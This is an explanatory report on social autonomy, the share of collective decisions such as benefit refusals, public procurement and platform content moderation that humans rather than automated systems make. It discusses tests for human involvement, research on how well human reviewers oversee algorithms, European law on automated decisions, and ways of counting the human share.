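# Social Autonomy and the Human Share of Collective Decisions

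## What collective decisions are and how systems came to make them

Social autonomy is the degree to which a society's human members, rather than automated systems, make its collective decisions, such as those in a benefits office.

Suppose a woman loses her job and applies for help with her rent. A clerk might check her form against the rules, perhaps ring her about a missing payslip, and then grant or refuse the claim. Or software might use her record to recommend a refusal, which the clerk could follow or overrule. Or software might process the form, refuse the claim and send the letter without any clerk seeing it. New Zealand may soon permit this last arrangement widely, though that would not mean it was already in use. A bill introduced in May 2026 would allow automated decisions on any benefit, according to *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival* (2026),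 a press release from the Green Party, which opposes the bill.

The refusal is a collective decision in all these cases. A collective decision is one that a group or institution makes, or that someone makes in its name, and that binds or substantially affects its members. The clerk acts for an institution when she refuses the rent money. A parliament's vote on the benefit rate and a union's strike ballot are also collective decisions, but the woman's own choice to apply is not. An automated system is any software that produces a decision or a recommendation, from a fixed formula to an AI agent, including software that advises the clerk and software that replaces her. Decision quality is how well a decision meets the standards that apply to it, such as accuracy, justice or welfare, whoever makes it.

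The term "social autonomy" is useful mainly because it separates who makes a decision from how good the decision is. If an office hands its claims to software, it may wrongly refuse fewer people or more, but its social autonomy falls either way. A clerk who sees a software recommendation on her screen is a harder case, because people dispute whether someone who follows nearly every recommendation still decides anything.

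Automation can also lower the human fraction of decisions by adding new ones, without taking over any that people already make. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. This definition leaves out functions that no human ever carried out. For example, software can rescore every claimant's record overnight, which no office ever had the staff to do, and each new score that triggers a letter is a decision nobody used to make.

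In this report, "social autonomy" applies to a whole society or institution. Computer scientists who study software agents use the term for one agent's independence from another with respect to some goal, as Sanchis (2007) explains in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*.

### A person's autonomy and a society's

*Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) describes a single person's autonomy as, at root, self-government, in which people develop their own sense of what matters, decide accordingly and act on it. It distinguishes local autonomy, over particular decisions, from global autonomy, over the course of a life. Its example of someone with only local autonomy is Bari, who is poor and isolated, and whose family and community expect her to look after relatives, cook and obey her husband, though she has latitude in how she does it. Humans make every decision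 that binds her, without any software, so her community has as much social autonomy as a community can have, but she has very little autonomy of her own. Her case matters to any defense of social autonomy because the concept doesn't specify *which* humans decide.

The opposite combination, in which citizens are better equipped but humans no longer run the institution they face, is now easy to imagine. AI agents already help people apply for benefits, make sense of complicated policies and write complaints, so a claimant who would once have given up may now get through. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 potential cases, in 11 jurisdictions, of surges in demand that AI may have caused. Some German social courts, for example, largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. The cases are only potential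 because the link to AI often rests on what officials or secondary sources assert, and only some of the surges that the paper charts begin around the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The quickest remedies, such as fees, tend to shut out people who need the service. An office that automated its own side instead would be making an understandable choice, but humans would then no longer run it.

One also cannot work out a society's autonomy by adding up the autonomy of its members. In *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) review research on trading markets, Wikipedia, Reddit and similar settings, and conclude that the collective outcomes do not follow from the behaviour of either the humans or the machines alone. They report that when humans and machines make decisions together, the machines add diversity, which improves accuracy and innovation, but human activity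 and engagement fall.

The same problem appears when people hand over private judgements. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) use "AI delegation" to mean adopting an AI's recommendation or framing in a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought. If millions of people delegate to a few similar models, their choices become correlated, even if each person chose freely and got decent advice. Nobody knows how common this is, and Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno concede that most existing studies measure willingness or self-reported use rather than actual reliance. A million similar pension choices are still not a collective decision in the sense above, because nobody makes them in a group's name. Private delegation bears directly on social autonomy when the person delegating is a voter, a juror or a clerk at work.

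### From advice to action without review

Engineers had to divide work between people and machines long before welfare offices did. In the standard account, published in 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split any task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree.

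For the choice of action, they used a ten-step scale that Sheridan had developed earlier with William Verplank. At step one, the computer offers no help. At step two it offers a full set of options, at step three it narrows them to a few, and at step four it suggests one. At step five it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at step six it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. At step seven it acts and then informs the human. At step eight it acts and informs the human only if she asks, and at step nine only if its program calls for it. At step ten it acts and ignores the human.

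For a benefits office, the important difference is between requiring a clerk's approval and giving her a veto. A refusal that needs approval waits if the clerk is ill or has 200 files to review, but under a veto it goes out unless she stops it. The office has the same staff, software and formal power to overrule in both cases, but under a veto, a clerk's failure to act counts as consent even when she is too overworked to review the case.

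The debate about military drones uses a coarser vocabulary. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon fires only on a human command, "on the loop" if it can fire by itself while a human watches and may override it, and "out of the loop" if it acts without oversight. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy*, a 2016 article in political philosophy, applies these labels to government, with tax enforcement as the example. The labels are useful but imprecise. His "on the loop" tax system issues recommendations and even court summonses automatically, but officials still choose whether to act on them, which on the ten-step scale is not much more than advice. Danaher also warns that a human in the loop may be unable to second-guess a system's output if the reasons behind it are too complex for a human to follow, a problem neither vocabulary captures.

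### Formulas, scores and agents

The oldest automated systems in government use software to apply fixed, human-written rules to each case. They can go badly wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme worked largely by averaging a year's income across fortnights. According to *Beware of Government by AI*, by Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, the government used it between 2015 and 2019 to pursue 433,000 welfare recipients for A$1.7 billion in supposed debts. A Royal Commission later found the scheme neither fair nor legal.

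For assessors, Australia's current Integrated Assessment Tool, which sets funding levels for aged care, works much like a formula. They collect the data, and the tool converts it into a funding class that they cannot change. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that many people who asked for reassessment because their health had worsened received a lower level of support, and that the health department received 834 requests for internal review after the tool became mandatory in November 2025. In an attempt to return such decisions to people, the Senate has since passed a bill to let humans override these tools, though it had not cleared the lower house when iTnews reported.

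Statistical scores came next. A model finds patterns in past cases, rather than following a rule someone wrote, and gives each new case a number, such as the likelihood that a claim contains an error. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model to help pick which claims for Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit, its staff should review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* quotes the department as saying that a member of staff will always make the decision on a selected case. The department also says the reviews have saved £1.7 billion, but that figure covers the whole review programme and is not evidence that the model works. Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab say 21% of reviews find a payment error.

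The British and Australian systems divide the four functions between humans and software in opposite ways. In Britain, software helps choose which files a human will open, and the human decides what happens to them. In Australia, a human examines the case and software decides the outcome. Claimants learn almost nothing from being told that a human is involved, since that is true of both systems.

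The newest systems are AI agents. An agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that takes a goal and works towards it in steps, such as reading documents, querying databases and sending messages, without an instruction for each one. The most ambitious plan is from the United Arab Emirates, which announced in April 2026 that it would move half of its government sectors, services and operations to agents within two years. Its prime minister said that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time" (Computer Weekly, *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*). The government has since shown early public-service agents at a retreat for ministers and senior officials, according to The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government*. By late November the Cabinet had approved a strategy and a shared platform for building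 agents (Faisal, 2026, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*).

How much these agents will decide is unclear. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the plan reckless and say the agents are supposed to work without human intervention, but that phrase is their interpretation and does not appear in the announcement they quote. Mohamed Roushdy, a technology executive at a UAE finance company, told Computer Weekly that 50% is achievable if it means services that AI assists or enables. He did not extend that judgment to fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

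Elsewhere the use of agents is more scattered. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026) describes Virginia using one to scan regulatory documents and Boston's chief information officer using another to analyse city data for policymaking. It also reports that more than half of US federal agencies are planning pilots, while fewer than a third have an oversight framework.

An Australian disability insurance bill would also let computer systems make "evaluative determinations", which its explanatory memorandum defines to include exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind. The bill therefore lacks the usual defence for automating a formula, which is that a formula leaves nothing to judge. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the bill would let a minister automate decisions that ordinarily rely on human judgement and would make them harder to review,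 iTnews reports.

### The threat of algocracy

Philosophers worried about this before AI agents were in use. Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of governance in which algorithms collect and organise the data behind decisions, and so structure and constrain what humans can do. He uses the term neutrally, and it does not imply that computers have seized power. The office where a clerk works from an algorithm's recommendation is already, to some extent, an algocracy.

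He sets aside the familiar complaint that such systems gather personal data covertly. His own concern is opacity, and the argument is short:

1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow humans to participate in it and to comprehend it.
2. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits the scope for both.
3. So reliance on such systems threatens legitimacy.

Danaher adapts David Estlund's argument about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best, by replacing the experts with algorithms. If good outcomes make a procedure legitimate, and some group is better at finding them, it seems that the group should rule. Estlund resists that conclusion because people are owed reasons they can understand, and the experts may be unable to give them.

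He supports the second premise with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm stores each item wherever there is shelf space. Workers understand the purpose, but they cannot find anything unless the system plots the route. He expects public systems to be hard to scrutinize because agencies keep them secret to stop people gaming them, the rules that machines learn are difficult to interpret, and each new algorithm builds on many others. The British benefits department now gives the first reason, saying that some of its model's criteria must stay confidential.

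Danaher argues that the state cannot coerce people as moral equals unless they can scrutinise the factors that count against them, so a claimant needs to know more than that the system looks for likely errors. This is a demanding standard, and much human administration would fail it too, since few claimants can find out what influenced a clerk. The first premise also combines human participation with openness to inspection, and social autonomy concerns only participation. A formula printed in a statute is open to everyone, even though it leaves the clerk nothing to decide. Nobody can inspect a clerk's hunch, which is fully human.

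Danaher does not recommend removing the systems. He grants that algorithms can catch tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss. He also takes seriously the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's claim that automation could protect minorities from officials' implicit bias, although he notes that software can copy the bias. The loss of participation and comprehension is then one drawback to weigh among others, which requires some idea of how large it is.

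Since 2025 more writers have treated the size of the human share of collective decisions as a question for research. *Self-governing systems* (2025) expects AI to take over advisory, supervisory and administrative roles, and lists measurement among the political questions that follow. It also distinguishes operational decisions, made under existing rules, from constitutional ones, which change the rules. Counting only operational decisions, such as those on benefit claims, would therefore miss the decisions that matter most. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno want researchers to find the point where consulting an AI becomes deferring to it. The same concern appears in the literature on "gradual disempowerment", the prospect that people lose influence over their institutions by small steps, and in a model from the research institute RAND of how much influence humans keep within a decision. Much of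 this research has yet to produce results.

### Three separate questions

Disputes about automated government tend to confuse three questions. The first is how large the human share is, meaning the fraction of a defined set of collective decisions that humans make, by a stated test and weighting. This is a factual question, but as the UAE's 50% shows, it can't be answered until somebody specifies the test. The second is why the share might matter if software would have decided as well as the clerk, or better. The third is how much error, delay and expense human decision-making involves. A person can greatly value being judged by a human and still not want to accept these for every parking fine.

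## When a decision counts as made by a human

Suppose a benefits clerk approves 200 recommended refusals before lunch without opening a single file. Depending on the test one uses, humans made all of those decisions or none of them. There are four plausible tests:

1. Approval: a human gives the final go-ahead before the decision takes effect.
2. Difference: a human judges the case, and the outcome would have been different if she had judged it differently.
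3. Understanding: a human knows the reasons for the outcome and could explain them.
4. Reversal: a human can undo the result afterwards.

The difference test has two parts because a person can have the power to change an outcome without her judgment affecting it. The clerk always has a button that would change the outcome, but if she never opens the file, nothing in it could lead her to press the button. Understanding a decision doesn't guarantee influence over it either. Australia's aged-care assessors may know why the tool chose a funding class, but they can't change the class.

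### Formal and real authority

Bosses rubber-stamped proposals long before software could write them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) uses an economic model to explain why a sensible boss would do this. It defines formal authority as the recognised right to make a decision and real authority as effective control over it.

In the model, a boss and her subordinate can carry out one project or none. The projects all look the same until somebody investigates. The boss's favourite would earn her a profit of $B$, and the subordinate's favourite would give him a private benefit of $b$, such as perks or less work. The boss learns all the payoffs with probability $E$, and the subordinate learns them with probability $e$. Each can raise that probability by working harder. If the subordinate's favourite goes ahead, the boss can expect only $\alpha B$, and if hers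 goes ahead, he can expect $\beta b$. The number $\alpha$, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how well his choice suits her.

An informed boss picks her own favourite. An uninformed boss won't pick for herself, because at least one project would be very bad for her and she can't tell which. If her subordinate is informed, she accepts his proposal, since $\alpha B$ is better than nothing. If neither of them is informed, they do nothing. When the boss holds formal authority, the expected payoffs are therefore

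$$u_P = EB + (1-E)e\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

$$u_A = E\beta b + (1-E)eb - g_A(e)$$

where $u_P$ is the boss's payoff, $u_A$ is the subordinate's, and the $g$ terms are their costs of investigating. The factor $(1-E)e$ is the probability that the subordinate has real authority. For example, suppose a clerk has time to investigate one claim in twenty, and her software has an informed recommendation for nine claims in ten. The software then settles 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%, of the claims, although the clerk may overrule it on every one.

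Anything that lowers $E$ transfers real authority, and Aghion and Tirole single out overload and urgency as causes. They observe that company directors who get involved only once they receive the annual report usually have to rubber-stamp it.

Part of the model doesn't carry over to software. Aghion and Tirole find that a boss can gain by giving up formal authority, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into investigating. The prospect of being overruled doesn't reduce software's effort. Software also has no perks to protect, so $\alpha$ has to measure how well the goal that an agency or vendor built in matches what the clerk would want if she knew the case. The part about information does carry over. In the model, a boss who investigates and agrees leaves the same record as a boss who never looked. For the same reason, it is hard to interpret a low override rate,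 which means that the human in charge changes only a small fraction of a system's recommendations.

### The tests on four hard cases

The table applies the tests to the hurried clerk, a legislature voting on an AI-drafted bill, a formula humans enacted decades ago, and Albania's planned role for its AI "minister", Diella, in awarding public contracts.

| Case | Approval | Difference | Understanding | Reversal |
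|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk who approves in seconds | Yes | Almost never | Seldom | Yes, usually after a complaint |
| Legislature and AI-drafted bill | Yes | On whether it passes, less often on its wording | Of its aim, perhaps not of each clause | Yes, by repeal |
| Decades-old formula | Of the rule only | On the rule only | Usually | Yes, by changing the rule |
| Diella in procurement | Promised | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear, though manual checks are promised |

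It is hard to say whether the clerk understands the decision. She can read out the reason on her screen, such as "undeclared income", but she doesn't know whether this woman had any income she didn't declare.

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters. Its sponsor, Ramiro Rosário, then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. The councillors judged that residents shouldn't have to pay to replace stolen meters, and they would have rejected the ordinance if they had thought otherwise, so the vote was a human decision by the difference test. That doesn't show that anyone weighed each provision. Aides and lobbyists have always drafted bills that members barely read, but in those cases a human chose the words. Members given a bill of several hundred pages to vote on the next morning would be in the position of Aghion and Tirole's overloaded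 boss.

The American poverty line, for example, comes from an old formula. Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the Social Security Administration, calculated the line in the early 1960s as three times the cost of a cheap diet, because a 1955 survey had found that families spent about a third of their income on food. The government still uses a version of the formula, adjusted for inflation. Anyone can follow the arithmetic and officials can replace the formula, so it does well on understanding and reversal. But nobody judges whether a particular family is poor, and most of the people who judged the rule left office long ago. Leaving the rule in place, like not using a veto, is a human decision in any given year only if somebody seriously considers changing it.

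### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, promoted Diella from a virtual assistant on the state's online services portal to the world's first AI minister. He promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025).

The legal documents give Diella no formal authority. Article 2 of the 12 September decree naming Rama prime minister, quoted in Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*, makes him responsible for "the establishment and functioning" of an AI ministry called Diella. The later decree appointing the other ministers omits Diella, and the Albanian Government's cabinet list mentions it only among Rama's duties. Some English reports, such as Manila Bulletin's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle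 corruption* (2025), translate the article's term as "Virtual Minister", but Rama is responsible under either translation. The president's office also said Article 2 assigns the prime minister a specific function, Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?* reports. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, DW explains. The opposition nevertheless treated the decree as an appointment and said it would go to the Constitutional Court, Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional* reported.

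Anila Bisha, the actress whose image and voice Diella uses, brought the first lawsuit over the avatar. She says she agreed to their use for a virtual assistant, not for a minister, and is suing the government and Rama for €1 million. A Tirana court refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case proceed, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026).

The system could still have gained real authority without any legal title. In October 2025 DW found no evidence that it had, and quoted an IT specialist, Besmir Semanaj, who called Diella "just a chatbot". The government's usage figures also suggest that it had not. According to a video message in Diella's voice, transcribed in 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, the system has handled over 3 million interactions and helped with more than 160,000 official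 documents, all in services to citizens. The use of AI in procurement is still mostly a plan. Rama now expects it to analyse risk and prepare paperwork (Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*). He has also announced a second system, Gjoni, and said that, contrary to the original idea, anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand (Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*).

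Manual checks would help, but a risk score can influence a tender well before anyone signs it, for example by determining which bids staff examine closely. Whoever controls the data behind the score therefore has some authority too. This is a concern in Albania because prosecutors suspect the heads of the agency that built Diella of rigging other tenders, according to *OCCRP*, 24 Ore's summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. Diella's development is not part of the case, and no court has convicted the suspects.

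Rama told the United Nations in September 2026 that no machine has democratic legitimacy. He said every decision that affects the public must still have behind it a legal mandate, a human institution and the name of someone who can be called to answer (Zëri's *Rama* (2026)). The hurried clerk meets that standard because she has a mandate, works for an institution and can be named.

Whether a person made a decision is a separate question from whether it is fair to blame her for it. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) set four conditions for assigning responsibility to individuals: nobody is responsible for what they did not help cause, nobody is responsible for more than they could foresee, at least one individual bears a real share, and the shares together account for the whole outcome. They prove that in their model no scheme can meet all four once the AI agents are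 autonomous enough and humans and agents influence each other in a loop. The result depends on the model's assumptions, and they checked it only on simulated groups.

### How well human reviewers correct systems

Many governments rely on human reviewers to catch a system's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, which in practice is close to the approval test, and most of these also let people request human review afterwards. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to overrule the system. Seven require "meaningful" human input. They associate meaningful input with being able to disagree with the system, understanding it and weighing all the relevant information, but none defines it precisely.

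Green concludes that people cannot reliably do any of these jobs. The studies he reviews describe two kinds of failure, only one of which reduces the human share.

Human oversight can fail because people defer to the system. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed roughly 40% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed almost none. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray saw similar deference when they observed London police testing live facial recognition. The system produced 42 matches. Officers judged 26 of them credible, though no rule obliged them to, and only eight proved correct. According to Green, neither training nor explicit instructions to verify the system's output eliminates the problem.

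People can also fail by overruling a system badly. American judges often detain defendants before trial when a risk score recommends release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green treats this as a failure of oversight, and it is one if we judge oversight by the quality of the decisions. But these judges plainly have real authority, since their judgment changes who goes to jail.

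Explaining the software's reasons does not seem to fix people's deference to it. In the experiments Green cites, explanations did not help people use predictions better and sometimes made them trust wrong recommendations more. In one study, people who could see how a model worked were worse at spotting its errors. Because a reviewer can follow an explanation and still be misled by it, understanding is a poor substitute for the difference test.

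Human review sometimes works. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a model scores calls about possible child neglect, staff overrode many of its erroneous scores. Asking people for a preliminary judgment before they see the recommendation also helps. A deeper problem is that agencies usually adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Clyde (2021) also argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that an office with enough people to review every decision properly would have had enough people to make the decisions itself. This is slightly overstated, since checking a well-prepared file can take less time than preparing one, but it fully applies to the clerk with 200 refusals.

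More recent work suggests that reviewers may get worse with time. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, argue that most AI systems give no sign when they are failing, so users can't tell when to stop trusting them and think for themselves. A radiologist can see that a patient moved during a scan, but she gets no comparable warning when a model meets a case unlike its training data. They also cite evidence of lost skill, including a study in which students who had used an AI tool to review each other's work gave shorter and more generic feedback once it was removed. That study did not follow the students long term, and *Autonomy by Design* reports no experiment of its own.

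The best-known workplace measurement comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in workload or in the mix of patients could explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, clerks who are expected to step in when an office's software fails may also lose some of the skill they need to do so.

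### Where European law draws the line

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents. Read literally, the word "solely" lets an institution avoid the rule by having an employee approve each automated decision without reviewing it. Green notes that European regulators anticipated this. Their guidance requires human involvement to be more than token, and Britain's data protection authority warned that rubber-stamping a decision doesn't take it outside Article 22.

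In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the number and the bank made the decision. The Court reasoned that accepting this would leave a gap in legal protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would have no duty to.

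In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Court gave more weight to the score's real authority than to the bank's formal authority. Its evidence was a finding by the German court that referred the case that a low score almost always leads to refusal. However, the judgment doesn't specify how much reliance counts as strong, so a bank that follows the score in 70% of cases can't tell whether its reliance qualifies.

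A later ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), concerned a woman who was refused a phone contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had actually used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. This protects the understanding of the person affected by the decision, who may not be the person making it.

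Legislators have since moved towards defining human involvement while permitting more automation. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and loosens the restrictions on such decisions for most kinds of data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR so that a fully automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

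### The objection that impersonal systems already rule

Some writers dispute an assumption this section may seem to make, that humans were in charge before the software arrived. David Runciman argues in *The Handover* (2023) that modern states and corporations are themselves artificial agents, which people built centuries ago and which outlast and overpower the people inside them. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi made a related argument in *The Economist* the same year, that markets and bureaucracies are already vast impersonal systems that process more information than any person could, and that language models are a new example of such systems. On this view, the woman who lost her rent money was dealing with an artificial system all along, and the clerk was part of it.

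Much of this is right. Aghion and Tirole open with similar examples, noting that shareholders have limited control over boards and that a president has real control over only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. No one person runs a whole institution, and institutions regularly produce outcomes that nobody in them wanted. Software doesn't change that. There was never an age in which citizens controlled their government, so automation can't be the end of one.

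But the objection confuses two ways of losing control. If a minister signs whatever her officials propose, she loses real authority to other people, so the human share stays the same. This is true even of an impersonal bureaucracy, as long as people make every judgment in it. The human share falls when the officials in turn sign whatever the software proposes, because then no human has real authority over the decision.

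It also matters that older institutions could act only through people. Applying a harsh rule took thousands of clerks, and some of them would bend it for a hard case, complain to a union or talk to a newspaper. Green describes this discretion as a mixed blessing, because a clerk who can make a kind exception can also make a prejudiced one. Software removes both kinds of exception, and it applies a changed threshold to every claimant overnight. The objection is strongest where clerks had already lost their discretion. If a clerk must apply a fixed formula without exception, replacing her with software eliminates jobs and perhaps some courtesy, but it removes no human judgment from the decision.

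A market price is usually not a collective decision, because nobody sets it in a group's name. A central bank's choice of interest rate and a company's decision to close a plant are collective decisions, even if both respond to prices.

### A working test

In the rest of this report, a collective decision counts as human if at least one person acting for the group or institution judged the matter on its merits, had the time and information to do so, and would have changed the outcome by judging differently. This is the difference test with an added condition about time and information. Approval alone is not enough because it is too easy to stage. A test based on understanding would wrongly include results that an assessor understands but can't change, and wrongly exclude the decisions of juries, which don't give reasons. The ability to reverse a decision is valuable but should be recorded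 separately, because a refusal that no human looked at was still automated even if someone could have reversed it.

The test is a threshold that a decision either meets or doesn't, although influence comes in degrees and needs separate numerical measures. The test also doesn't measure the quality of a decision, so the judges who override a score to jail people count as human decision-makers. When a minister signs something her officials have properly considered, the decision counts as human, whether or not she read it.

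Adopting a rule and applying it count as separate decisions. Adopting the poverty line was one human decision, and each automatic refusal under it is an automated decision. An official who sets the threshold at which software flags a claim has made a decision about the threshold but not about the claimants. When legislators vote on an AI-drafted bill, its passage or defeat counts as a human decision, and so does any provision that a member or an aide weighed. If an office has no evidence of whether its clerks read the files, its decisions count as unknown, even if a person's name is on every letter.

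## Counting the decisions that humans still make

Once there is a test for whether a human made a decision, the human share of any set of decisions is a weighted fraction. Give each decision $i$ a weight $w_i$, and let $h_i$ be 1 if a human made it and 0 if software did. Then the human share is

$$H = \frac{\sum_i w_i h_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

or, in words, the summed weights of the human-made decisions divided by the summed weights of all the decisions. If every weight is 1, this is the number of human-made decisions divided by the total number.

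The arithmetic is easy, but it requires three choices first: what counts as one decision, which decisions to include, and how to weight them. Each choice can change the answer a great deal, even if everyone agrees about what happened in the office.

### One office, several answers

Suppose an office makes 1,000,000 decisions a year. Software handles 900,000 renewals worth 100 euros each, and clerks decide 100,000 new claims worth 5,000 euros each. The renewals come to 90 million euros and the claims to 500 million. The human share is therefore 10% by number and 500/590, or about 85%, by money.

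The answer changes with the weights. Suppose each renewal affects one person and each claim affects a family of three, and the office needs one week to correct a mistaken renewal and 26 weeks to correct a mistaken claim.

| Weight | Automated renewals | Human-decided claims | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 900,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
| Money | €90 million | €500 million | 85% |
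| People affected | 900,000 | 300,000 | 25% |
| Weeks to undo a mistake | 900,000 | 2,600,000 | 74% |

None of these is the true figure. Money is a sensible weight for someone worried about the budget, but 100 euros matters more to a family with nothing in the bank than to one with savings. The office also has to weight decisions by the amount at stake rather than the amount paid, because refused claims pay out nothing and would drop out of the calculation. Reversibility is probably the most important consideration for decisions that do lasting harm, but it has no natural unit. Measuring it in weeks works tolerably well for benefit payments, but not at all for a deportation that nobody can undo.

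The definition of a single decision matters just as much. Perhaps the 900,000 renewals are monthly renewals for 75,000 people. If the office counted one decision per person per year, it would have 75,000 automated decisions and 100,000 human ones, and the human share by number would rise from 10% to 57% without any change in who does what. The share by money would stay at 85%, because twelve renewals of 100 euros add up to the same amount as one of 1,200. The share by number is very sensitive to how an office divides its work into decisions, which also makes it easy to manipulate.

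Decisions about rules are better reported separately. By number, adopting the renewal rule is one human decision in a million. Weighting it by everything it governs would count the same 90 million euros twice.

Which decisions are counted matters most when an office adds automated work. A million new automated checks a year, each leading to a letter, would cut this office's human share by number from 10% to 5%, even though the clerks would decide as many claims as before. Measuring a trend therefore requires a fixed set of decisions, much as a price index requires a fixed basket of goods. Publishing the number of human decisions next to the share also helps.

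Counting all decisions together can also hide the ones people care about most. Many systems can only approve, and pass every doubtful file to a clerk. If the renewal software works like that, humans make a tenth of the office's decisions but all of its refusals. A claimant who has been refused her rent money would reasonably want to know the human share of refusals alone.

Finally, an office often can't tell whether a clerk properly considered a file. It can then calculate the human share twice, counting every unknown decision first as automated and then as human. If the office has evidence of proper consideration for only half of its 100,000 claims, the human share lies between 5% and 10% by number and between 42% and 85% by money. It could narrow that range with fairly little work by drawing 1,000 claims at random and checking who opened each file and for how long, since a sample of that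 size is usually accurate to within about three percentage points. The office can't determine from logs how much the clerk's judgment influenced the result, so that needs other measures.

### Content moderation in the European Union

The biggest public record of automated decisions covers social media posts and product listings. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes or restricts something a user posted must give the user a "statement of reasons". Online platforms must also send these statements to a public database, which the European Commission has maintained since 25 September 2023. The removals and restrictions are collective decisions, because a company makes them in its own name and they bind its users.

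In early September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 245 a second. Platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

The other 57% is at best an upper limit on the share of decisions made by humans, and only if the platforms' labels are right. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) explains that platforms choose between three labels, "not automated", "partially automated" and "fully automated", and state separately whether software found the content. "Partially automated" could describe a moderator who studied a post for ten minutes or one who clicked through it in a second.

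The figure is also largely about shopping. According to Kieran Maynard's monthly tally, *DSA Transparency Database*, a few marketplaces account for most of the volume, and Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products a month. Delisting a pair of shoes counts as one decision, the same as suspending a journalist's account.

The labels are unreliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares all 630 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted to the database for the second half of 2025 with the reports that the same platforms publish about their moderation. Since July 2025 the reports have had to follow a common template, and the European Commission has matched the template's categories to those in the database so that outsiders can check one against the other.

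The check found inconsistencies in how platforms reported automation. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as not automated, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X made practically all of them on the day the content appeared. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, while their owner, Meta, described extensive automated moderation in its reports. An early audit, *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), had already found the same contradiction at Meta, which persisted two years later despite a new template.

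Some of this difference may arise because Meta draws the line between "partially" and "fully" automated decisions in a different place in each set of figures. When Trujillo and colleagues combined the two categories, Facebook's two sets of figures differed relatively little. Facebook and Instagram sent more than a third of the 630 million statements, so relabelling them all as fully automated would raise the automated share for the eight platforms by more than 35 percentage points without changing moderators' work.

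Nor do the two sources agree on how many decisions there were. For actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules, the counts were:

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
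| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |

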